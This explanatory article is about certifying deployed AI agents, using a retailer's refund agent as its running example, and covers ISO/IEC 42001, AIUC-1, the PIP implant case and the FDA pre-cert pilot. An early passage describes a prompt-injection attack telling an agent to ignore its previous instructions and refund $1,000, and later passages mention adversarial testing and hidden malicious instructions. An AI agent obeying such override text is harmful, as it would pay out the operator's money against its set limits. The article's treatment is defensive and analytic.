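# Certifying deployed AI agents: what should be certified, what a certificate shows, and whether it carries over to another deployment

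## What certification is and what an AI agent consists of

Certification is a formal statement, usually from an independent body, that something meets stated criteria. Household appliances, factories' quality systems and food-safety workers can all be certified, and AI agents are a newer candidate. An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to choose actions and carry them out through software tools. Companies now let agents pay out money, change code and place orders without a person approving each step. Buyers and regulators would like someone other than the seller to vouch for these agents.

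For example, a retailer might use a customer-service agent that answers questions about orders and may refund up to $200 on its own. The retailer has configured the agent on a software vendor's platform, and the vendor rents the underlying model from an AI company. A customer writes that a kettle arrived with a cracked lid. The agent finds the order, checks the claim against the returns policy, calls the payment system to refund $45 and writes an apology, without an employee looking at any of it.

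### The parts of an agent

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* names the model, the tools and the instructions as the core components, and adds protective filters and a way of handing over to a person. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding, the software that equips the model with tools. In the retailer's case the parts look like this:

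| Part | In the retailer's agent | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A large language model that reads the conversation and picks the next step | AI company |
| Instructions | The returns policy rewritten as steps, with rules on when to stop | Retailer |
| Tools | Functions for finding an order, sending an email and starting a refund | Vendor, on top of the retailer's own order and payment systems |
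| Permissions | Read access to order records; refunds up to $200 | Retailer |
| Memory | The current conversation and notes from the customer's earlier ones | Vendor |
| Filters | Checks on incoming messages and outgoing replies | Vendor, with options for the retailer |
| Human oversight | Staff who decide on larger refunds and read a sample of transcripts | Retailer |

How reliable a control is depends on where it is implemented. The $200 limit could be in the agent's instructions or in the code of the refund tool, and the two versions would look the same in a sales demonstration. If the limit is only in the instructions, the model will usually follow it, but a customer can try to persuade the model to ignore it. OpenAI illustrates this attack with a message telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions and refund $1,000, with several layers of filters between the message and the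 refund function. If the limit is in the tool's code, a refund above $200 fails whatever the model outputs, though the code might still allow six refunds of $190.

People also disagree about what counts as part of an agent. OpenAI includes tools. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) includes the model, its memory and its scaffolding, but treats tools as part of the environment. Under that narrower definition, the retailer could replace its payment software and still have the same agent. A certificate about refunds should probably use the wider definition, because whether the $200 limit holds may depend on the payment software.

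Very different agents can share a model. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 prominent agents and found that nearly all rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. They point out that this concentration could simplify evaluation, since evaluators can focus on a few models. Certifiers would benefit from this if the model alone determined how an agent behaves.

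It settles less than one might expect. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, took 30,859 recorded runs from 22 benchmarks and asked how well a ranking would survive a change in the conditions of the test. Their measure is

reliability = σ²(object) / (σ²(object) + σ²(error))

where the first variance comes from lasting differences between the things under comparison, and the second from anything else that can reorder them. It runs from 0 to 1. When the object was a fixed pair of model and scaffold, reliability lay between 0.935 and 0.994 across benchmarks. When the object was the model alone, it lay between 0.148 and 0.841. Part of the gap arises because some models suit some scaffolds better than others. That fit is signal for a buyer choosing a finished system, and error for anyone trying to rank the models themselves. More tasks of the same kind hardly help: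 with the scaffolds in the data, even an unlimited supply would raise the reliability of a benchmark's model ranking by about 0.10 at most.

So a good score for the model is weak evidence about the retailer's agent. It may well be even weaker than the benchmark results suggest, because the benchmarks varied the model and the scaffold but not a shop's permissions, its returns policy or how attentive its staff are.

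A single agent runs as many copies, much as one computer program can run as several processes. Chan and colleagues use the term agent instance for the model and its supporting software as they run for one particular user, with their own conversation history, memory and set of available tools. The retailer may have hundreds of instances running at once. One might be helping a first-time buyer whose parcel is lost, while another has notes from a customer's six earlier complaints. Because instances can behave differently, Chan and colleagues propose certificates that anyone can match to the particular instance they are dealing with. Such a certificate might list the tools the instance can access or state its degree of autonomy.

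### The roles in a certification

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) defines certification as the attestation that a product, process, person or organisation meets specified criteria. The object of certification is the thing being examined. The applicant controls the object and asks for the certificate. The assessor checks the object against the criteria, the certifier issues the certificate, and the audience is the people the certificate is meant to inform.

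Suppose the vendor wants a certificate to show to shops. The vendor is then the applicant, and the customer-service agent is the object. The assessor is a testing firm that runs trial conversations and inspects the configuration. The certifier is the body that reviews the firm's findings and signs the certificate, though one organisation could do both jobs. The audience is the retailer, its insurer and perhaps its customers.

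The applicant's role is hard to assign to one party. The vendor controls the software, but the retailer wrote the returns policy and set the $200 limit, so the vendor can hardly answer alone for the agent as it runs in the shop. Staufer and colleagues describe agents built on business platforms as a joint product of the platform and the business user, with neither side fully controlling or seeing what the other has contributed. The platform's maker cannot foresee every use, and the business cannot inspect the model.

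A certificate should therefore state exactly what it certifies. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes to do this with an operational envelope, a formal list of the actions the agent may take, the subjects it may deal with, the safety properties that must hold in every run, the regulations that bind it and its level of autonomy. The certificate then links one version of the agent to the evidence from its tests. Certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI, cover the organisation, whereas those under AIUC-1, a standard written for agents, cover the agent.

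Sources use the word "certification" differently. Cihon and colleagues include self-certification, in which applicants certify themselves, but warn that this creates a conflict of interest. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in the NIST guide *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, reserve the word for statements by an organisation independent of both maker and user, and call the maker's own statement a supplier's declaration of conformity. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the field, has a further category, second-party activity, for checks by someone with a user's interest in the object. If the retailer tests the agent before buying it, the test falls into this category. It may be excellent evidence for the retailer, but it doesn't give anyone else an independent view.

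### Practices that resemble certification

An evaluation measures how an agent behaves, for instance how many of 500 trial refunds it gets right. Somebody still has to decide whether the result meets the criteria and sign that decision. An audit collects evidence about an object and compares it with requirements set beforehand. A certifier may rely on an audit, but an audit can also end in a private report.

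Carnahan and Phelps describe accreditation as an independent check that an assessor or certifier is competent and impartial. A testing firm's accreditation is therefore not evidence about the agent itself.

A licence is permission from a public authority to do what would otherwise be unlawful. Certification comes close to licensing when the law requires it. For example, the US Federal Communications Commission requires certain radio transmitters to have a certificate from a private body that the commission has approved.

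Cryptographic attestation establishes a much narrower fact. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes that selected actions carry a proof that a formal specification has been checked. For a refund, the specification might be that the order exists and the amount is at most $200. A digital signature shows even less. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its web requests, so a website can confirm that a request came from that product, but the signature doesn't show whether the request was sensible.

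A certificate is not a warranty. According to a note to the ISO/IEC definition of attestation, the assurance an attestation gives does not in itself provide contractual or other legal guarantees. Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces this definition for a European data-infrastructure project.

### Why buyers want certificates

The retailer could try out the agent for an afternoon before signing a contract. It would learn whether the agent writes politely and can find an order, but much less about how accurately it handles refunds over thousands of conversations. Cihon and colleagues call such accuracy a credence attribute, a quality that outsiders can detect only as a trend over repeated observations or at great cost.

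Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* why a single try is a poor guide. They tested 15 models on general-assistant tasks and simulated airline customer service, running each task five times. They score consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, as does one that always fails. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only 0.36, yet a buyer who tries the task once will most likely see it succeed. In the customer-service tests, every model's most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which is still the retailer's main risk, though the newest models broke the rules far less often than older ones.

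Some qualities would stay hidden however long the trial lasted, such as whether the vendor tested the agent before release, who can edit its instructions, and whether anybody reads the transcripts. Cihon and colleagues call these Potemkin attributes, meaning that outsiders cannot identify them without information from inside the firm. Public documents rarely provide that information. Of the 30 agents in the index by Staufer and colleagues, whose cutoff was the end of 2025, 25 had no published internal safety results and 23 had no information about third-party testing. The index drew on public material and correspondence with developers, so some of those firms may have tested thoroughly without disclosing it. A buyer cannot tell these firms from the careless ones, but an assessor with inside access could, and a certificate would also give the thorough firms some credit for their testing.

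### How certificates fail

A certificate helps only if it is accurate. Cihon and colleagues call it symbol-substance decoupling when a certificate misdescribes what it certifies. Suppose the retailer's agent holds a certificate stating that a person approves every refund above $200. The assessor read a manual describing the approval step, but nobody switched that step on in the live system, and the agent has been issuing $400 refunds without approval. The term also covers the opposite error, refusing a certificate to an agent that meets the criteria. From research on older certification schemes, Cihon and colleagues draw two remedies, either of which might have caught the missing approval step: qualified independent assessors who gather their own evidence, and assessment that continues after the certificate is issued.

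An accurate certificate can still fail its purpose if the criteria are wrong. In means-ends decoupling, the object meets the criteria without achieving what they were meant to achieve. Suppose the approval step works perfectly and no refund above $200 is issued without a signature, but the agent pays $150 to anyone who claims that a parcel arrived broken. The certificate is true, yet the retailer is losing money in the way it hoped to prevent. Adding a criterion against unjustified refunds might help, but the vendor could satisfy it by making the agent refuse honest claims as well. Cihon and colleagues call this the waterbed effect, where pressing a problem down in one place makes it rise in another.

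A retailer with such a certificate still has three questions to answer. The first is whether the certificate should cover the vendor's policies, the agent as the retailer has configured it, or perhaps each refund. The second is what a pass in trial conversations shows about how often the agent will pay the wrong person, and how long that stays true if the vendor changes the model next month. The third is whether any of the evidence carries over if a sister company that sells $900 phones installs the same agent with a higher limit.

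## Certifying an organisation's policies and processes

If the retailer asks its vendor for independent assurance, the vendor may well offer an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The standard, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning an organisation's policies and objectives for AI and the processes it uses to achieve them. Such a certificate relates to the customer-service agent only as one of the vendor's products.

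### How an organisation earns the certificate

The vendor first sets the scope, meaning the activities and AI systems that its management system covers. The scope can be a single department, according to *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* by the AIQI Consortium, an industry group that works on AI standards. A vendor that sells both customer-service agents and hiring software could get certified for only its hiring software.

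Next the vendor assesses its risks and selects controls, which are measures against particular risks, such as requiring a second engineer to review every change to an agent's instructions. An annex to the standard lists controls, and the vendor records in a "statement of applicability" which of them it uses and why it leaves out the others. The vendor must also audit itself and correct any problems it finds.

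An outside certifier then audits the vendor in two stages. In stage 1 the auditors mostly read documents and judge whether the vendor is ready for stage 2. In stage 2 they interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow the documented processes. To check the review rule, an auditor might pick eight changes from the past six months and ask who approved each one. If two have no reviewer, the auditor records a nonconformity and the vendor has to address it. Someone outside the audit team decides whether to grant the certificate.

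The certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier returns for a shorter surveillance audit in each of the first two years, and for a fuller recertification audit before the certificate expires. Between audits, the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate, or narrow its scope. A vendor that updates its model every month would make about a dozen updates between audits, so the auditors have to rely on the vendor's own procedure for handling them. They have little to judge that procedure against. The AIQI Consortium knows of no widely adopted standard for keeping performance consistent when a firm retrains or replaces a model.

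### The rules for certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025), adds AI-specific rules to the general ones for certifiers of management systems. Some of these concern independence. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name, or outsource the certification work.

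Other rules set minimum qualifications for auditors. Each auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent training, at least four years of work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI. They also need 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience of ten audit days or three management-system audits. The team as a whole must know about AI risk assessment, data quality and bias, and be able to trace a harmful incident back to the part of the management system that failed. Lead auditors should have taken part in three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, although three information-security audits are accepted instead for up to two years after the year of publication. Some lead auditors may therefore know much more about information security than about AI.

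Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the client intends to withhold anything confidential, such as source code, raw data or records of how well a control works. The certifier then decides whether it can audit adequately without that material. If it can't, it must postpone the audit until the client arranges access. Two vendors could therefore hold the same certificate although only one let the auditors see its code.

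### What the certificate asserts

A certificate for the retailer's vendor would mean roughly that, at the time of the audits, the vendor had a management system for the activities in scope that met ISO/IEC 42001, with the controls in a particular version of its statement of applicability. ISO requires the certificate to identify that version. The certificate must also carry a notice that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The vendor can advertise that the company holds a certificate, but the certificate gives it no right to put a mark on the agent.

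The retailer would learn something useful from this, because an outsider has looked at practices that the retailer can't see for itself, such as what the vendor does after a complaint.

The retailer would not learn from the vendor's certificate whether the $200 limit is in the refund tool's code, which model the agent runs on, or how often the agent pays the wrong person. A certifier can grant the certificate without anyone running a trial refund. The certificate also does not cover the parts of the agent that the retailer sets. The AI company, the vendor and the retailer could each hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate even if no auditor had examined the finished agent.

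The AIQI Consortium thinks a newly formed company could obtain a certificate before it is fully operational, provided it can show that it has suitable procedures and governance structures. That is reasonable for a management-system standard, but such a certificate can't reflect any record of how the company's agents behave.

### From good processes to good behaviour

The argument for relying on the certificate anyway is that well-run organisations tend to make better products. For the retailer's agent, this holds only if four things are true. The vendor's processes must address unjustified refunds, the failure the retailer worries about. Staff must follow those processes between audits as well as during them. Following them must lead the vendor to improve the agent, for instance by moving the $200 limit from the instructions into the code. And the improvement must reduce unjustified refunds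 in practice. An audit gives decent evidence that staff follow the processes, at least in the records the auditor samples, but very little evidence about the number of unjustified refunds.

If certified vendors turn out to have better agents, the reason may be selection, because careful firms are the ones that apply, or an effect of certification, because preparing for audits makes firms more careful. The difference hardly matters to a retailer choosing between two vendors. It matters to a regulator considering compulsory certification, who needs certification to have an effect, because once every vendor must have a certificate, holding one no longer distinguishes the careful firms. A vendor that hopes certification will improve its own agents also needs it to have an effect.

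### Evidence from workplace safety

Nobody seems to have published an outcome study of ISO/IEC 42001 yet. The best available comparison is probably workplace safety. OHSAS 18001, which ISO 45001 later replaced, was also a management-system standard, and governments and insurers count injuries at workplaces whether or not they are certified.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, linked certification records for 1995 to 2016 from some of the world's largest certifiers to injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They found that workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. To estimate the effect of certification itself, they matched certified workplaces with uncertified ones that had looked about equally likely to seek it, and compared how injuries changed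 in each group. They estimate that certification reduced all cases by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%. To illustrate the 20% figure with invented numbers, if certified workplaces went from 50 cases to 36 (a ratio of 0.72) while their matches went from 50 to 45 (0.90), the estimated effect would be 0.72/0.90 = 0.80, a 20% reduction.

*Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) found that Danish workplaces that adopted certified safety management already had fewer severe accidents before certification, and found no further reduction afterwards. The study compared 805 adopters with 12,297 matched non-adopters from 2010 to 2018. The adopters' rate of severe accidents was 14% lower than the non-adopters' two years before certification (rate ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.76 to 0.98) and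 15% lower three years after it (0.85, 0.75 to 0.97). Accidents of all reportable kinds did not fall either. Dyreborg and colleagues note that the early advantage might come from firms improving while they prepared for the certificate, a real benefit that a before-and-after comparison would miss.

The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. A rough calculation, which treats the Danish before-and-after figures as independent, puts the change in severe accidents anywhere between an 18% fall and an 18% rise. The Danish study could therefore have missed an effect not much smaller than the American one.

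Where researchers do find an effect, it varies a lot with the kind of firm. Macpherson and colleagues matched 346 firms certified under an Ontario safety programme with 310 uncertified firms, using data from 2009 to 2020. Injuries that led to lost working time fell 28% more in the certified firms, but injuries without lost time fell no faster. Certification had no measurable effect outside construction or in small firms, and they warn that unmeasured differences between certified and uncertified firms may explain part of the result in construction. Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, studied 211 US-listed manufacturers and found that safety improved after certification compared with what would be expected without it. The gains were larger in firms with more complex and tightly linked operations.

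Workplaces with a safety certificate do seem to be safer on average, and in some industries getting one probably improves safety. But the averages differ by only 15 or 20%, so many certified workplaces are still more dangerous than uncertified ones. A certificate is therefore only modest evidence about the one vendor the retailer is buying from.

ISO/IEC 42001 may also have less effect than OHSAS 18001. OHSAS 18001 had one main aim, and the researchers measured exactly that. An AI management system has to deal with data quality, security and ethics, among other things, so its effect on refunds could easily be smaller. Feedback is also weaker, because a vendor may never learn that its agent granted a refund it should have refused, whereas a factory manager knows when someone breaks an arm.

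### The PIP breast implants

Averages are also a poor guide to the worst cases. From 1997 to 2010, the German company TÜV Rheinland certified Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of silicone breast implants. TÜV Rheinland acted as a notified body, an organisation that European governments designate to check manufacturers before they put the CE mark on certain products. It assessed PIP's quality system for design, manufacture and final inspection, and examined the design file for the implants. Neither task involved routine tests of finished implants.

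The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, records that TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed its approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007. In March 2004, TÜV Rheinland also certified the implant's design, which specified a silicone gel of the Nusil brand, but PIP had been filling implants with an unapproved gel since October 2002. According to the Bundesgerichtshof's *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020), a judgment by Germany's federal court of justice, TÜV Rheinland announced its audits in advance. Before each one, PIP switched production back to the approved gel and hid every trace of the industrial silicone it normally used.

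PIP deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its computer records but left the Nusil entries in place. Those entries showed that PIP bought no Nusil gel in 2004, when it made about 20,000 of the implants, as many as in the previous three years combined. Auditors who compared the two figures would have known that PIP was using something else in the implants. According to the Cour de cassation, TÜV Rheinland's auditors checked the purchasing department in their audits from November 2004 onwards.

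French inspectors found the substitution in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation the same month. Since the manufacturer had no money, injured women sought compensation from the certifier.

One of them was Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. She sought €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, arguing that checking invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. Germany's federal court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the medical-devices directive required. In its *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), the EU court held that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or go through the manufacturer's business records. But if there is evidence that a device may not comply, the notified body must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court added that a notified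 body's role is to protect the people who receive the device, but it left the conditions for liability to national law.

National courts then reached different results. In 2020 the Bundesgerichtshof considered a health insurer's claim for about €50,000 for further operations on 26 women. It ruled that patients could not rely on the contract between PIP and TÜV Rheinland, but that a claim in tort, the law of civil wrongs, was possible in principle. It sent the case back, but none of the German claims succeeded in the end. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023), the company's own account, reports more than 240 German decisions in its favour and rejected claims in Belgium, Italy and Spain.

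French courts disagreed for years over whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found no fault in 2015, but the Cour de cassation overturned that decision in 2018. In February 2021 the same appeal court, hearing other claims, held the company liable. According to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), the certifier should have compared gel purchases with production. The mismatch would have called for an unannounced visit, which would have exposed the fraud. The court accepted 13,456 claimants and awarded each a provisional €3,000 for anxiety. It rejected the claims of 6,205 others who could not show that they had the certified model. The Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) also found TÜV Rheinland liable, for a limited period, but an appeal court in Versailles had ruled for the company in January 2021.

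In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV Rheinland had breached its duties of control, care and vigilance. But it set aside the part of the Aix judgment that held the company liable for implants from April 2001 on, because the fraud began only in late 2002 and the auditors could not have spotted the mismatch before November 2004. It also quashed the Versailles decision and sent the open questions to an appeal court in Lyon, as Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. Some victims had by then received larger sums. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports that 13 women won an average of €16,555 each, according to their lawyers. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) cites two more French rulings, from 2024, on when a certifier can be liable for inspections it should have made.

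TÜV Rheinland has a serious defence. Its *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) points out that its task under the rules was to verify procedures, not to test final products, and that criminal courts recognised it as a victim of PIP's fraud. In court, the company argued that reconciling the gel accounts was harder than it sounds, because PIP bought many raw materials for many products and held stocks from earlier years. It also argued that the implants' recorded rupture rate stayed in line with other makers' until late 2009. If that is right, even a certifier monitoring results in the field would have had little warning for most of the period.

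One fraud can't show how often management-system certificates mislead people, but it does show that a certifier can approve the documented process while the factory runs a different one. This is a clear case of symbol-substance decoupling. A check of records would still have caught it, provided the auditor compared two records that ought to agree. An auditor of the retailer's vendor could similarly count the refunds above $200 in the payment system and compare the total with the number of signed approvals. If there are 310 refunds and 45 approvals, the approval step isn't working, even if the manual says it is.

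### The FDA's precertification pilot

In July 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) started a pilot to find out how far assessing a medical software developer could replace reviewing its products. Developers update this software often, and the FDA's device law dates from 1976. The pilot was for developers with a strong "culture of quality and organizational excellence". The FDA planned to appraise each developer once, review each of its products more lightly, and then monitor how the products performed in use.

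The FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) reports that nine firms took part in the pilot. There were so few because a US agency needs special approval to collect the same information from ten or more parties.

In the appraisals, FDA staff met the firms' engineers, security specialists, clinical teams and managers. They looked at areas such as risk management, change control and testing, and collected about 250 indicators and metrics, including complaints, defects and rollbacks (returns to an earlier version of the software). They learned more from indicators of how a process performed over time than from the written procedures alone. The FDA noticed that some firms could show they followed their procedures, while more mature firms could also name occasions when an indicator had led them to improve the process or the device. A retailer could similarly ask its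 vendor what the vendor last changed because complaints went up.

The FDA then tested whether an appraisal could replace part of a product review. It started with old applications, substituting a summary of the appraisal for some of the usual software documents. Reviewers could work with either a bare statement that the firm was precertified or a full report, but a summary with an intermediate level of detail raised more questions than it answered.

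Later the agency took new applications and compared the ordinary review with a mock package combining the appraisal and a streamlined product review. Every product still went through the ordinary review, and the mock packages did not affect any decision.

This second test made little progress. The FDA could run it only on applications under its De Novo route, for new types of device with no equivalent on the market, and the nine firms produced few of those. Any special requirements set for a participant's device would also have applied to similar devices from firms outside the pilot. The agency could not require participants to supply extra information, and what they volunteered was hard to compare across firms. It had also begun the appraisals without fixed criteria, to avoid committing itself too early, and the results were too vague to base decisions on. The FDA ended the pilot in September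 2022, concluding that the approach was impractical under existing law and that a new approach would need legislation.

The pilot gives very little evidence either way on whether a good appraisal predicts a good product. The FDA based it on the premise that rigorous processes result in safe and effective software, but never properly tested that premise. A proper test would have appraised many developers against fixed criteria and then checked whether the products of the higher-scoring ones failed less often. The FDA could not do this with nine volunteers and few devices.

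The FDA did reach a narrower judgement, that appraising a firm would not be enough to replace product-specific reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. Information about how a firm develops software can be used for several of its products, but the FDA considered product-specific reviews especially valuable for novel and higher-risk devices. Even for low-risk devices, it said more work was needed to identify any for which the appraisal alone would be enough. It suggested that a future system could appraise developers of devices at every risk level and review individual products only for what an appraisal cannot show. For the retailer's agent, that would include how it handles refunds.

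## Certifying a particular agent

AIUC-1 is the main certification scheme in use that examines both an agent and the company behind it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also arranges insurance for AI agents, published the standard in 2025 and updates it every quarter. If the retailer's vendor holds an AIUC-1 certificate for its customer-service agent, testers have at least tried to make the agent misbehave.

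The scheme now has a fair number of users. In August 2026 the accounting firm KPMG announced a certificate for its aIQ Capture platform and named Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable as other holders. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the financial software company BlackLine followed in November. Fin is a customer-service agent from the software company Intercom, so it is the closest of these to the retailer's agent.

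### How a vendor gets an AIUC-1 certificate

The vendor first chooses which of its agents to certify. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that helped develop the standard, says a company with several agents typically begins with the riskiest, such as those that make the most decisions on their own or see the most sensitive data. The vendor then describes the agent's architecture to an auditor and names the people responsible for it.

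The security executive Lenny Zeltser objects that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent" and lets the vendor choose both the scope and the auditor. If the retailer's vendor sells one agent that pays refunds and another that only answers questions about opening hours, it could get a certificate for only the second and still advertise its "AIUC-1 certified platform". The advice to start with the riskiest agent doesn't prevent this.

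Next, AIUC's staff compare the vendor's policies, technical documents and safeguards with the standard, and help the vendor fill the gaps. For example, they might find that the $200 refund limit exists only in the agent's instructions, and the vendor would then move it into the refund tool's code. The retailer benefits from that fix whatever happens afterwards. But AIUC then tests agents it has helped to prepare, a conflict of interest that the ISO rules for management-system certifiers would not allow.

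AIUC then tests the agent, and an accredited auditor examines the controls. Descriptions of the audit differ in emphasis. *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, from the British standards body BSI, describes an audit of operational controls (governance, policies and processes). The accounting firm Sensiba describes a review of production code, configuration and logs. Sensiba sells these audits and has a reason to make them sound thorough, so a buyer should ask which code the auditor read.

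The auditor writes up the findings in a report, which can run to about 100 pages according to GRC Engineer's *AIUC-1*, a podcast interview with an AIUC co-founder and an auditor from the firm Schellman. The retailer should ask for this report, because a badge on the vendor's website doesn't show which tests the agent initially failed or how the vendor fixed the problem.

Schellman estimates that the whole process takes four to eight weeks for most organisations, and Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* gives four to ten weeks. The certificate is valid for 12 months, during which outside testers must repeat the technical tests at least every three months.

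The quarterly retests are one of the scheme's best features, since an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier normally returns only once a year. But Zeltser points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit. A certificate from January may therefore look the same in October whether the July retest went well or badly. He advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest retest.

The standard's quarterly updates add to the confusion. *AIUC-1*, an entry in a security wiki, takes "AIUC-1 certified" to mean that an agent meets the latest update. According to the entry, the second update of 2026 focuses on agent permissions, third-party risk and the security of MCP, a protocol for connecting agents to tools. On Zeltser's reading, an agent that passed its audit in February need not have met any requirements added in that update. His reading is safer for a buyer, who can check by asking which version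 of the standard the auditor used.

### What counts as evidence

Published counts of AIUC-1's requirements differ mainly because the standard changed. Aguardic, a compliance software company, says there were 51 until AIUC merged two into others in early 2026, leaving 49. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, a listing of the January 2026 version, also has 49. The requirements cover six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society.

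Since the early 2026 update the standard labels the evidence for each requirement as legal, technical, operational or third-party. For the retailer's agent, the four kinds might look like this:

| Evidence | What the assessor examines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Policies and contract terms | A policy on how long the vendor keeps customers' conversations |
| Technical | Code, configuration and logs | The line in the refund tool that rejects amounts above $200 |
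| Operational | Records of what staff do | Signed approvals for last month's larger refunds |
| Third-party | The agent's responses in outside tests | Attempts to get a refund for an order that doesn't exist |

Most of the requirements do not involve outside tests of behaviour. In the 2025 text, only six of the 51 did, covering attacks on the agent, harmful outputs, outputs outside the agent's purpose, other risks defined by the customer, invented facts, and tool calls. The rest were mostly for safeguards, plans, records and policies. For example, the first two of the seven data and privacy requirements, all of which are mandatory, are for policies on input and output data.

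Testing is a larger part of the scheme than its share of the requirements, six out of 51, suggests, because one requirement can take hundreds of trial conversations to check and another a single document. Still, a vendor could truthfully claim to meet 45 of the requirements without any outsider having tested its agent.

Reading the code sometimes gives better evidence than testing. If the $200 limit is in the refund tool's code, an engineer can see that it applies to every request, including ones no tester would think of. A thousand failed attempts to get a $201 refund would be weaker evidence. But reading the code can't show whether the agent will accept a customer's lie about a broken kettle, so the assessor has to test that and count the mistakes.

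Some requirements need both kinds of evidence. AIUC-1 requires vendors to prevent one customer's data from reaching another. The newsletter Resilient Cyber notes that existing security audits check this separation in the infrastructure but not in the agent's reasoning. An auditor might find that the vendor keeps each shop's orders in a separate database, but a tester would still want to ask the agent, in several ways, what the previous customer complained about, to see whether it reveals that customer's data.

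Certification could still miss the retailer's main worry, unjustified refunds. Fin lists the common risks in customer service as data leakage, invented answers, malicious instructions hidden in messages, unsafe tool calls, harmful outputs and weak handover to staff. A $150 refund to a customer who lies convincingly need not involve any of these, since the agent can call the right tool, stay within its limit and write a polite email. A tester looking for unsafe tool calls might well pass that conversation. The retailer's best chance is probably the requirement on customer-defined risks, if it can persuade the vendor to include unjustified refunds before the tests start.

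### What UiPath's certificate covers

UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, holds one of the better-documented certificates. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Schellman did the audit and that it included three products: Agents; Autopilot, an assistant; and Intelligent Extraction Processing, which pulls data out of documents.

The scope lets a buyer check whether a particular UiPath product is on the list. But "Agents" is a product that UiPath's customers use to build their own agents. One customer might build an agent that sorts invoices and another an agent that pays them, with different instructions and tools. The product name doesn't show which agents the testers built, what tools they connected or which model they used. A buyer would have to look for those details in the audit report.

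The number of tests in an AIUC-1 certification seems to depend on what the vendor submits. UiPath's *AIUC-1 certification* quotes AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani, who gives a figure of more than 2,000 technical evaluations, while KPMG reports just over 900 tests for its own platform. Given this difference, IT Brief New Zealand is probably mistaken in presenting a figure similar to Dattani's as a feature of the standard itself.

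The 2,000 tests were also spread over three products and four kinds of risk, which IT Brief New Zealand lists as data protection, operational boundaries, resistance to attack and error prevention. An even split would have given each combination of product and risk about 167 tests, which could be plenty for finding a common fault but far too few for a rare one. The total doesn't show how many tests the agents passed, or what score AIUC would have accepted.

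The list of requirements doesn't make it easy for a buyer to repeat the tests independently. LatticeFlow AI's catalogue has a place for concrete pass-or-fail evaluations linked to each control, but it had none for AIUC-1. LatticeFlow AI may simply not have added them yet.

UiPath holds both ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 certificates and describes the difference between them fairly. It presents the ISO certificate as validation of its governance, while AIUC-1 is, in its careful wording, "designed to validate" that its agents behave safely in real conditions. Schellman and AIUC examined three products in a particular state, mostly under test conditions, but what happens in a customer's office depends on what the customer builds.

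### The AICPA and AIUC's combined offering

On 19 October 2026 the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, announced a joint certification with AIUC. Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reports that the two organisations call it the "first comprehensive, independent review of business risk" from AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as combining AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an existing AICPA framework.

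American companies already routinely ask for a SOC 2 report when they buy software. For the report, an accountant examines a service provider's controls over security and, if the provider chooses, over availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report gives the accountant's opinion on the design of the controls at one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months. For the retailer's vendor, the accountant might check whether former employees lost their access to the order database. Because a SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion and not a certificate, the word "certification" applies only to AIUC-1.

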